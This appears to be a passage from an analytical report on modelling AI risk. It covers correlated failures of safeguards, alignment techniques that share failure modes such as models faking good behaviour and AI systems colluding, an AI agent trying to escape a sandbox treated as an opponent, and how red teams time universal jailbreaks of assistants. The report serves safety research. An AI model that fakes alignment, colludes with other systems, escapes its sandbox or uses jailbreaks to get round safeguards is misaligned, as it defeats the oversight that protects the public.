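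When c is above about 36%, layered controls do worse than one strong monitor that the fault does not affect, which has an incident rate of 1.093%. This comparison favors the monitor. If the fault disables the monitor just as often as the layered controls, the layered controls do better at any c below 100%. They do worse only if they are much more exposed to the fault than the monitor is, for instance because all four controls depend on one login system and the monitor runs separately.

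The average also doesn't show when the incidents would happen. A misconfiguration usually affects every run until somebody fixes it. If c is 10% and the fault lasts for a whole evaluation, nine evaluations in ten will have about 3 incidents per thousand runs and the tenth will have about 25. A company could run several evaluations with the lower rate and still learn very little about c.

### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

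Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in a different kind of safeguard, the techniques developers use to make AI systems behave safely in the first place. They chose seven techniques and seven failure modes, which they define as conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. For each of the 49 combinations, they judged from the research literature, without running experiments, whether the technique was exposed to the failure mode.

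Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models: human feedback, where people rate a model's answers; AI feedback, where another model rates them; and weak-to-strong training, where a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, and their combined work is used to train a stronger one. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act.

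| Condition | Techniques exposed to it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
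| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow task causes wider misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Safety training generalises in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

A developer who combined the three convenient techniques would still face five conditions under which all three could fail. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, which is that safety training generalises dangerously, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining the two. They know of no one who has built debate into a highly capable general-purpose system.

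The table is more useful as a list of things to investigate than as an input to a simulation. It contains no probabilities, so a condition that is nearly certain to arise counts the same as a remote one. Two techniques exposed to the same condition also may not fail on the same occasion. Some entries are disputable too. The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to faked good behaviour or collusion, but elsewhere the paper says it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They leave out monitoring and other controls that work after training, though they consider these promising as extra layers because they differ so much from training techniques.

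### Opponents who choose where to attack

The product formula assumes that attackers don't respond to the safeguards. An attacker who learns that one route is well guarded can try another, which a model with fixed attack rates leaves out. Suppose attackers use two routes equally often, and 40% of attempts succeed on each. A narrow safeguard cuts success to 4% on the first route but does nothing on the second. A broad safeguard cuts success to 25% on both. If attackers don't change routes, the narrow safeguard is better, with 22% of attempts succeeding overall. If they all move to the second route, it achieves nothing and 40% succeed. The broad safeguard is the better choice if more than one in six of the attackers on the first route would switch.

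Citing earlier research, Alotaibi and Ahmed note that defences can look strong against a fixed set of test attacks but do much worse against attackers who adapt to them.

Adversarial risk analysis replaces the fixed attack rate with a model of the opponent's decision. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, explain how it works from the defender's side:

1. The defender describes what the opponent wants, what he can do and how likely he thinks each action is to succeed. She doesn't know these things, so she gives each a range of values with probabilities.
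2. A computer draws one set of values, finds the best action for an opponent who has them, and repeats this many times.
3. The share of draws in which an action comes out best is her estimate of how likely the opponent is to take it.
4. She chooses the safeguard with the best expected result for herself, given those estimates.

If the opponent can see the safeguards, she has to repeat the second and third steps for each option, because his best action may change.

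Classical game theory also models opponents who choose their actions, but it generally assumes that each side knows what the other believes and wants. Banks and colleagues consider this unrealistic when opponents hide information. They also object that it tends to recommend expensive protection because it assumes the opponent will do the most damage possible. Their own method requires the defender to guess how the opponent reasons. The opponent may not think strategically, or may be trying to anticipate the defender's analysis.

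### A worked choice of security controls

Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2024) use the method in *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* to choose controls for a company that rents out self-driving cars. The company has 3,400 euros to spend. It can buy a firewall, a module that protects the cars' machine-learning software, and a package of patch management and intrusion detection, and it must take out one of two insurance policies. A terrorist group and a criminal gang see what it has bought before they act, and either can attack one of two competitors instead.

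The gang wants customer records to sell. With the published inputs set to their averages, its best attack on unprotected cars is worth about 26,000 euros, after allowing for the risk of getting caught, and an attack on a competitor is worth about 14,500. The machine-learning module lowers both the gang's chance of success and the number of records it can reach, which reduces the value of the same attack to about 3,900. The gang would then usually attack a competitor instead. The simulation records this as no loss, which is reasonable for the company but would mislead a regulator, because the harm has only moved to another company.

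The best affordable combination was the module, the patching package and basic insurance. It cost 2,300 euros and left an expected loss of about 22,800 euros over the year. Replacing the patching package with the firewall raised the expected loss to about 48,200 euros. All three controls with basic insurance would have cost 3,450 euros, which was 50 euros over budget. An operator would probably want to know how much spending the extra 50 euros would reduce the expected loss.

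The adaptive attackers had little to do with patching's lead over the firewall. The simulation also includes denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable, at an average of 32 a year whatever the company buys. By a hand calculation from the published inputs, these attacks account for about 21,000 euros of the loss with patching and about 44,000 euros of the loss with the firewall. Patching also has a lower assumed chance of a breach than the firewall for every attack that either safeguard works against, so it would very likely have done better even if the attackers never adapted.

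The figure of 32 comes from the number of US transport organisations that reported such attacks in 2022, not from the rate of attacks on one company. In the paper's reported sensitivity test, the best combination stayed the same when the company's attitude to risk varied. It would be more useful to vary the attack rates and the attackers' aims, and to report whether the ranking changes when the attackers stop adapting.

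An AI agent that is trying to get out of a sandbox can also be treated as an opponent, and Ozer and colleagues name adversarial risk analysis as a natural next step for their model. But Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that an AI system can discover and exploit ways to fail that nobody knew about. The defender's model includes only actions that somebody has listed, so an undiscovered route remains a structural omission however carefully she models the agent's aims.

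### What a better model would need

Analysts can reasonably treat dependence and adaptation as reasons to improve a simulation rather than abandon it. Dependence is easy to represent. Suppose that 10% of the time, conditions are such that three safeguards each independently fail half the time, and that otherwise each independently fails 5% of the time. Each safeguard then fails 9.5% of the time overall. Multiplying those rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.09%, but the true rate is 1.26%, almost 15 times higher. A Bayesian network extends this to many variables by making the probability of each depend on the ones that influence it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends such networks for representing dependence between the steps of an attack, but warns that well-calibrated numbers are hard to get from experts.

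Test data can supply some of those numbers if the tester runs every safeguard on the same inputs and records which safeguards miss each input, not just each safeguard's overall miss rate. Joint misses are rare, so this requires many more cases than testing one safeguard. In Yang's test, the rules and the judge both missed only seven of the 560 actions, which is consistent with a true joint miss rate between about 0.5% and 2.6%.

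Testing safeguards separately on the same inputs still does not show how they behave together, because one safeguard can change what the next one receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated from separate results that a stack of seven safeguards would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. The separate results also underestimated how many attacks would get through, wherever the test was precise enough to tell.

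To estimate c, an operator would need records of how often its controls were misconfigured or switched off and which ones failed together, along with a map of the accounts, suppliers, networks and staff that the controls share. It could add to those records by running drills, such as disabling a shared account in a closed test environment and checking which alarms still work.

To model how opponents adapt, the analyst needs evidence about their goals, their resources, their knowledge of the defences and their other possible targets. The most useful evidence would show how their behaviour changed after a new safeguard appeared. Banks and colleagues say the probabilities of the opponent's actions are the hardest quantity to obtain in practice.

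It is easier to study how AI agents adapt to safeguards than how criminals do. A company can run the same agent thousands of times against each version of a sandbox, let it choose its own route, and count how often it switches to a different one, although an agent that recognises the test may behave differently. The company can't rerun a human attacker, so for deliberate misuse it has to rely much more on records of past attacks and expert judgment.

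## Modelling misuse: making help harder to get against limiting the damage

A developer can measure how long people take to get forbidden help from an AI assistant, even though it can't rerun a human attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds an "uplift model" on that measurement. The model converts hours spent evading safeguards into an estimate of uplift, the extra risk from an AI system being available.

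The model covers novices who try to cause large-scale harm, for example by making a dangerous virus. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. In this section, the named event is "a novice's attempt succeeds". Anything that makes the assistant's help harder to get, including an account ban, is therefore an upstream control, and limiting the damage from a successful attempt is downstream mitigation.

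### Measuring the time it takes to get help

The developer begins with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of the route to harm. A red team, people the developer pays to attack its safeguards, then tries to get the assistant to answer them. The testers can word requests however they like and start with the easiest ones. Once the assistant is public, they can also search the internet for jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) or buy them on black markets, as a novice might. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected assistant would give. It then plots a curve for each tester, relating time spent to requests fulfilled.

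Account bans would disrupt this test, because a banned tester stops looking for jailbreaks. So Clymer and colleagues let testers keep their accounts, but tell them when they would have been banned and add a time penalty. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that testers can't use. Contractors earn a bonus for beating the safeguards and shouldn't own shares in the developer, since shareholders gain when a product passes its tests.

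The developer combines the curves and extends them into a single function, E(r), the total time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.

### From hours to harm

The other inputs come from experts, some of whom draw on tests of what the assistant can do:

- *a* is the number of attempts a year, and *D* is the expected damage from each success.
- f(t) describes how long people will keep trying. It is the probability density of an attempt lasting for time *t*.
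- p_none(t) is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds if there is no assistant, and p_unprotected(t) is the chance if there is an assistant without safeguards.
- *Q* is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time with the unprotected assistant.

The risk in any scenario is the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the chance of success averaged over how long attempts last:

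R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The three scenarios differ only in which success curve goes into the formula. Uplift is the difference between two of them:

Uplift = R(protected) − R(none)

The protected curve comes from the unprotected one. A novice who needs *r* answers would take r/Q to get them from an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the same progress takes longer by the evasion time:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

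Suppose a novice makes three requests a day, so 90 requests take 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds a third of a day to each request, the same 90 requests take 60 days, and the novice's chance of success after two months is what it would have been after one month without the safeguards.

The paper's formula for the risk with no assistant contains a misprint. It uses the unprotected success curve instead of p_none, which is defined in the list of inputs but appears in no printed equation. A developer who programmed the formula as printed would compare the protected assistant with the unprotected one, and would conclude that releasing any assistant with working safeguards makes the world safer.

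Each kind of safeguard changes a different quantity in the model.

| Safeguard | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Refusal training, and classifiers that block harmful requests and answers | Raises E(r) |
| Account bans and identity checks | Raise E(r) by the time each new account takes |
| Patching known jailbreaks, and paying people to report them | Raises E(r) by making misusers search again |
| Societal measures that make attempts fail, such as hardening critical infrastructure | Lowers p_unprotected and p_none |
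| Societal measures that limit the harm from a success | Lowers D |

The developer controls only the first three. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the paper by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions societal resilience as an alternative way to keep risk down. Some of the paper's authors work at AISI.

### A worked example

In an invented example, half of all attempts last one month, 30% last three months and 20% last six, for an average of 2.6 months. Each month of work adds 2 percentage points to the chance of success with an unprotected assistant, and 0.5 points without an assistant.

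With an unprotected assistant, the average chance of success is 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.2 × 12% = 5.2%, so expected harm is 5.2% of *a* × *D*. With no assistant, it is 1.3% of *a* × *D*. A government and a developer are considering two options: safeguards on the assistant that double the time needed to make any given amount of progress, and a societal measure that halves the damage from a success.

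| | Expected harm with the assistant | Expected harm with no assistant | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.2% | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| Time doubled | 2.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Damage halved | 2.6% | 0.65% | 1.95% |
| Both | 1.3% | 0.65% | 0.65% |

The two options result in the same total harm, but doubling the time does better on uplift. Halving the damage also reduces the harm from people who never use the assistant, a benefit the formula does not include.

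If the societal measure were slightly better, total harm and uplift would rank the two options in opposite orders. Cutting damage by 60% lowers total harm to 2.1%, which is better than doubling the time, but leaves uplift at 1.6%, which is worse. The same conflict arises for any cut between 50% and 67%. It would disappear if the analyst always subtracted the risk as it stood before either option was introduced. Halving the damage would then leave an uplift of 1.3%, the same as doubling the time.

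### Total harm or uplift

Which harm to count depends on who is choosing. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that a core measure of AI safety should be harmful capability uplift, which they define as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. This measure suits a developer deciding whether to release a product, because the developer is responsible for what the product adds. A government that could fund either option should count total harm, since it also has to protect people from attacks planned without AI.

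Two safeguards can reduce AI's contribution equally and still differ substantially in the number of deaths they prevent. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that epidemics started by lone attackers would cause 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI, and 14,000 if AI systems could coach people through the laboratory work and the planning. He assumes that an epidemic would kill as many people in either case, so halving the deaths per epidemic would lower the two figures to 1,000 and 7,000. A safeguard that removed half of AI's contribution would lower the 14,000 to 8,000. Both options cut the deaths added by AI from 12,000 to 6,000, but the second leaves 1,000 more expected deaths a year in total. Righetti's 90% range for the 14,000 runs from 1,200 to 305,000, so the gap between the options is much less certain than the arithmetic suggests.

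Uplift also depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example in a draft scale for grading jailbreaks. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been rated severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

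A rival's badly protected assistant can lower measured uplift in the same way. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that two of four leading models withstood its attacks and the other two broke for under $300 each, about 1% of the budget that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice. Suppose that in the worked example a rival's assistant already gives misusers 1.5 points a month. The risk without the company's own assistant is then 3.9%, and releasing it with no safeguards adds only 1.3 percentage points, for a total of 5.2%. Both companies could accurately report that they added little to that total.

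Safeguards on one assistant also cannot bring expected harm below the level that exists with no assistant, which is 1.3% in this example. The formula for the protected curve gives a lower figure, 0.52%, if the safeguards make everything take ten times as long, because it assumes that a misuser keeps evading them however long that takes. A real misuser would give up on the assistant and work without it. In this example, increasing the time more than fourfold therefore achieves nothing more, and only societal measures can bring total harm below 1.3%.

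That is one reason to want both kinds of safeguard. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gave a median yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median fell to 0.4%, close to their 0.3% estimate for today, if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% estimate is for both measures together, so it doesn't show which would reduce the risk more.

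### Paying once or paying every time

The worked example assumes that every request takes extra time. A universal jailbreak works on almost any request, so an attacker spends extra time only once, to find it. If the search takes a month and later requests take no extra time, attempts that last one month achieve nothing, longer ones lose a month, and expected harm falls from 5.2% to 3.2%. The search would have to take about 1.6 months to bring harm down to 2.6%, as doubling does.

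Measured times are much shorter than that. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have examined. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one model's protection against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to break that of a model released six months later. The later model took about forty times as long to break, but when a misuser loses only one working day out of several months, the expected harm is still about 5.1%. AISI expects a novice to need far longer, but a two-week search would still leave expected harm at 4.2%, and a misuser who finds the jailbreak posted online doesn't have to search at all.

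Patching can force a misuser to search for jailbreaks repeatedly instead of once. Suppose a jailbreak takes a day to find, and the developer detects it and trains it away after one day of use. The misuser then spends a day searching for every day of progress, which doubles the time and reduces harm to 2.6%, even though each jailbreak is no harder to find. A developer that compared safeguards only by the hours needed to find a first jailbreak would miss this benefit. Patching works only on jailbreaks that the developer learns about, through its classifiers, public reports or a bounty.

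The curve also has to match the threat. AISI finds the same model much easier to break on other kinds of request than on biological misuse. The speaker in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* says some providers' latest models take about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

Averaging evasion times across people causes a subtler error. If safeguards triple the time for half of all misusers and don't slow the other half, the average time doubles, but expected harm falls only to 3.5% because the misusers who aren't slowed cause most of it. Clymer and colleagues allow for such differences by defining E(r) as a random quantity, but they use a single number for it in their formula for the protected curve.

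### If the safeguards suddenly fail

Safeguards that hold at launch may not hold later, when many more people are looking for ways around them. Clymer and colleagues use a Monte Carlo simulation to ask what would happen if, on one particular day, a universal jailbreak made every safeguard useless. Each run works as follows:

1. The computer draws random start dates for the attempts.
2. Until the jailbreak appears, each attempt's chance of success rises along the protected curve.
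3. When it appears, the program finds the point on the unprotected curve with the same chance of success. The attempt continues from there at the faster rate.
4. For each day, the program adds up the expected successes among attempts that end then, and converts the total into a yearly rate of damage.

In the published example, the risk levels off some months after launch, rises once the jailbreak is public, and crosses the developer's threshold three months later. The hypothetical developer has promised to fix such problems or restrict access within one month, so the researchers judge its response fast enough. The three-month figure comes from illustrative parameters, and the researchers call the one-month deadline arbitrary. As printed, their pseudo-code double-counts progress made before the jailbreak, which would overstate the risk afterwards.

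In the worked example, suppose safeguards have doubled the time it takes to get help, so expected harm is 2.6%, and then they fail. Expected harm rises to 3.6% after one month, 4.6% after three and 5.2% after six. The rise is gradual because attempts already under way got part of their help at the slower pace. A developer with a threshold of 4.6% therefore has three months to act, while one with a threshold of 3.6% has only one month. The closer a developer's safeguards keep expected harm to its threshold, the less time it has to act when they fail.

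If the developer restores the safeguards after a month, the lapse adds about 0.2% of *a* × *D* to the year's harm, compared with 2.6% for a lapse that lasts all year. A fast response therefore looks very valuable in this model, but the calculation assumes that the number of attempts stays the same after a universal jailbreak becomes public and that misusers keep asking only a few questions a day. Both assumptions are doubtful. Someone who expected a fix could collect every useful answer in the first week, before the safeguards were restored.

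The month the developer needs to respond also begins only when it identifies the problem, so if the threshold is three months away, it has two months to notice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers who find one have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

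An episode in June 2026 gives some idea of how quickly a company can act. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on the company's new model three days after its release, having learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone that day. It restored access 19 days later with a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests.

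Those 19 days fit within the one-month limit, but the case is much easier than the simulated one. The bypass was narrow, and Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws. The suspension also followed a government order, not the company's own estimate of risk. In a statement in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), Anthropic said that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, and that it aimed to make them very expensive to produce and to detect successful attacks quickly.

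### Which assumptions could change the ranking

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They acknowledge that some are false but say that all can be made conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Conservative assumptions are enough for a developer who wants to know whether risk is below a threshold, but someone choosing between safeguards also needs to know which option each assumption favours.

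| Assumption | A more cautious version | If it is false, the model is too kind to |
|---|---|---|
| Success takes at least two weeks of work | Include shorter attempts | Patching and other responses that take time |
| The number of attempts is fixed and spread evenly over the year | Assume more attempts | Damage limitation, if safeguards put people off |
| Attempts are independent | Assume that misusers share jailbreaks | Safeguards on the assistant |
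| The assistant affects risk only through the time needed | Assume more damage per success when AI helps | Either, depending on what else AI changes |
| Misusers make the same requests in the same order, whatever the safeguards | Let the red team choose its own order and wording | Safeguards on the assistant |
| Misusers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing from more | Let them stockpile answers | Safeguards on the assistant, especially fast responses |

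The number of attempts affects the ranking if safeguards deter people the assistant would otherwise attract. Suppose an unprotected assistant raises the number of attempts by half, so that harm is 7.8% of the original *a* × *D*. Safeguards that double the time and also deter the newcomers reduce harm to 2.6%. Halving the damage instead reduces it to 3.9%, so the options no longer tie.

Other models do allow for newcomers. Righetti assumes AI would double the share of capable science graduates who try to make a virus. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds cyberattacks as a fraction of the existing number, and assumes most of the unskilled people AI draws into the most sophisticated kinds of attack will fail.

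Dependence between attempts doesn't change expected harm as long as each attempt has the right chance of success, because expected harm is a sum over attempts. But if one misuser posts a jailbreak online, the evasion time falls for everyone. A red team without access to such posts will overestimate the safeguards, while a measure that limits damage works as well as before.

The assumption that AI only saves time is probably the hardest to defend. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes nine models of cyberattacks in which AI adds to risk through the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack, and no single factor dominates. A developer could enter a higher *D* for attempts with AI help, but would have to decide whether safeguards that slow the misuser down also reduce that extra damage.

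Misusers are also likely to adapt to safeguards, for example by splitting a suspicious question into innocent-looking parts or taking it to another assistant. The red team can do both, so its results should already include some of this adaptation.

Clymer and colleagues recommend setting the number of requests per day at an upper bound, to be conservative. This is cautious in testing, because the red team gets more answers from each jailbreak before the developer patches it. But in the formula for the protected curve, a higher number can lower the estimate of harm and so make the safeguards look better. If evading the safeguards takes a third of a day per request, a novice who makes three requests a day takes twice as long as with an unprotected assistant, and expected harm is 2.6%. At six requests a day, with the unprotected success curve unchanged, the work takes three times as long and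 the estimate falls to 1.7%.

Caution can also distort a comparison when the analyst applies it to only one option. The red team is supposed to be more skilled than real novices, so a safeguard that doubles the red team's time might triple a novice's and reduce harm to 1.7%. If the analyst compares the red team's figure with a best guess about damage, the two options look equal when the safeguards are actually better. To rank options fairly, the analyst needs a best estimate and a range for each one, and should use the cautious figures only to check the threshold.

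### What the estimate is for

Clymer and colleagues designed the model as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in the setting where people will use it. The developer's broad claim is that the assistant doesn't raise a certain class of risk above a threshold. The developer breaks this into three smaller claims that evidence can support: that the assistant could add serious risk only by helping novices along one route, that the developer's safeguards and policies keep the risk from that route below the threshold, and that the safeguards stay in place. Under these policies, the developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is low enough, keeps testing the safeguards after release, and corrects problems within the month.

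The evidence for these claims varies in quality. Paid testers provide measurements of evasion time, but the example gives only "expert assessment" as evidence that the six assumptions are conservative and that experts have chosen cautious parameters. The case is also hard to make for threats that need only a few requests or that unfold faster than the developer can respond.

Clymer and colleagues warn that their toy model has highly uncertain parameters, and that a developer should treat its results with caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. They still think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Without one, a developer who learns that its safeguards take seven hours to break has to guess whether that is a lot. The model at least shows that the answer depends on how long attempts last and whether the misuser has to spend the seven hours again.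 They also warn against making every input as cautious as possible, because repeated false alarms burden companies.

Better red-teaming would improve only one of the model's inputs. Even a good laboratory trial of what novices can do with AI would leave most of the steps between that ability and real-world harm unmeasured. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a repeat of one such trial found a fivefold uplift from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Modellers have to rely largely on expert judgment for the number of attempts, the time people will put into them and the damage a successful attempt would do.

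## Filling the model with expert estimates

Modellers who have no statistics for an input can use expert elicitation to get an estimate and a range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step version of this method for AI. Their organisation, SaferAI, then applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

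The nine models estimate how much damage attackers would do with and without AI. They don't include any AI safeguards, but an analyst can add one by supplying another estimate.

### Four factors and a chain of steps

The six steps are to choose the scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the factors without AI, choose test scores that indicate what an AI system can do, ask experts how the factors would change at each level of ability, and combine the answers. Every scenario has the same four factors:

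Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In the scenario that SaferAI describes most fully, ransomware gangs of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through a flaw in public-facing software, copy the company's data, encrypt the originals and demand payment. The best guesses without AI are 10 gangs, 200 attempts per gang each year, a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack, which multiply to about $102 million a year.

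Even the figure of 10 gangs depends on several judgments. The researchers knew that one large ransomware group had worked with about 190 partners, and assumed 700 partners across the eight groups they considered. They estimated that about 200 of these were gangs of the right size, then assumed that 40% go after companies this small, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through software flaws. Published figures on stealing and encrypting were so inconsistent that the researchers chose the one that was easiest to use. Their range for the number of gangs is 1 to 40.

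The chance of success depends on nine steps, each of which can fail, such as getting in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights and spreading to other machines. SaferAI represents them in a Bayesian network, with arrows from the AI system's test scores to the factors and from each step to the next. The steps form an event chain, so SaferAI multiplies their probabilities.

The network leaves out some plausible connections to keep the work manageable. For example, the number of gangs doesn't depend on the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more gangs. A safeguard that makes attacks harder would therefore not reduce the number of gangs in this model.

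### What the experts had to answer

SaferAI linked AI ability to the factors through two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains real software flaws that an AI system has to find, exploit or fix. For each factor, the experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they assumed it was the hardest one an AI system could reliably solve, then estimated the factor for a gang with full use of that system.

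The conversion works only if AI systems solve tasks roughly in order of difficulty, and they don't. The best BountyBench result that SaferAI used came from a system that had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. The conversion treated it as able to find the 14 easiest and nothing harder. Some of the links between tasks and factors are also weak. The estimate of how much ransom a gang can collect is based on Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but the researchers doubt that either benchmark is very informative about ransom payments.

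SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed a modified Delphi procedure, in which experts estimate separately, discuss their differences and then estimate again. For every combination of factor and task, each expert gave the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. SaferAI asked for estimates in this form because it reduces overconfidence. The experts did not have to agree in the second round or change their answers.

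With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to produce 50 sets of answers per round, with reasons. This took so long that the nine experts covered only the ransomware scenario just described. SaferAI used language models for the other eight scenarios.

In the discussion between rounds, some experts doubted that AI would bring in many new gangs, because the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation is not technical. One operation, for example, had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners. Others expected newcomers to work without an established group, using old ransomware code that anyone can download. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI system that is good at hacking would be any good at negotiating a ransom. Either question would be harder to investigate if the experts had only rated the risk as "high" or "medium".

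### One estimate, from range to distribution

For example, the most likely chance of getting into the company's network without AI is estimated at 60%, with a 90% range from 25% to 90%. The computer turns these three numbers into a Beta distribution, the kind of curve between 0 and 1 that Ozer and colleagues used for their inputs. By a hand calculation, Beta(3, 2.33) fits well, with its peak at 60% and about 90% of its weight between 25% and 90%. Its average is 56%, slightly below the best guess, because the range extends further down than up.

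The program fits a curve of this kind to each expert's answer for each factor. (Quantities such as the number of gangs get a related curve that can extend beyond 1.) It then pools the answers by Monte Carlo simulation:

1. It picks one expert at random, with an equal chance for each.
2. It draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves.
3. It calculates the yearly damage from those values.
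4. It repeats this many times and collects the results.

Taking all the values in a run from one expert matters when some experts are generally more worried than others. Suppose one expert expects 20 gangs to make 400 attempts each, and another expects 5 gangs to make 100 each. Their totals are 8,000 and 500 attempts, which average 4,250. If the program picked an expert at random for each value separately, the average would be only 3,125. However, the program still draws each of a single expert's factors independently. It therefore ignores the state-of-knowledge correlation between steps that depend on the same judgment of attackers' skill, which makes the total look too certain.

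For the step of getting in, the simulated experts' pooled estimate with the best AI systems of October 2025 has a most likely value of 66% and a range from 18% to 93%. The most likely value has risen by six points, but the bottom of the range has fallen by seven. The fall is hard to explain, since a gang that found the AI useless could stop using it.

### How wide the result is

When the program combines all the factors for this scenario, the 90% range for expected damage with AI is about $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, with the top about 200 times the bottom. For an AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion.

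The most likely value with the 2025 systems is about $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million given for attacks without AI. Comparing these figures doesn't show how much AI adds, because the $102 million is a product of best guesses and the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution. The two kinds of estimate can differ widely. With AI, for example, the most likely values for the nine steps multiply to about 11%, but the simulated chance of success peaks at 1.6%. One low draw can make the whole product low, so low results are common, while a few very high ones pull up the average. SaferAI avoids this problem by measuring uplift as the average with AI divided by the average without it.

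No single factor explains most of the uncertainty, so better evidence about any one of them would not narrow the range much. The range may also be too narrow for an operator worried about the worst cases, because the experts estimated the average damage per attack rather than how much damage a single attack could do. Murray and colleagues think this probably understates risk where rare attacks do most of the harm, and they recommend modelling those attacks separately. A comparison of safeguards that doesn't do this could undervalue a measure that mainly limits the damage from rare, severe attacks.

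### Language models in place of experts

SaferAI gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and had it estimate the factors in the role of each one. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values. The main finding, that AI increases expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, is based on these simulated experts' estimates.

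In the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell. The simulated experts said this was because AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. The researchers found a second cause in how the simulated experts set their ranges. Some of the ranges for damage without AI stretched far to one side, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the average. This also reduced individual factors in some of the other scenarios, so the count of seven depends partly on how the language model sets ranges.

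Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the cost of recovery, were as much as 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 1. The differences between the two groups multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

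The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, and their ranges were narrower, especially for the most capable AI systems. They were not five independent sources, because one language model produced all their estimates from five different descriptions. Their narrow ranges could easily mislead someone who took them as a sign of knowledge.

The instructions may explain part of the gap. In their published prompts, Murray and colleagues tell the language model that it has been overconfident in the past, and to remember that AI errors slow attackers down and make failure more likely. In the description of the network defender, they also ask for conservative estimates of what attackers can do. An analyst who used simulated experts to compare safeguards would need to test whether different instructions change the ranking.

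The human experts also made mistakes. One estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they had overlooked the figure without AI. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability.

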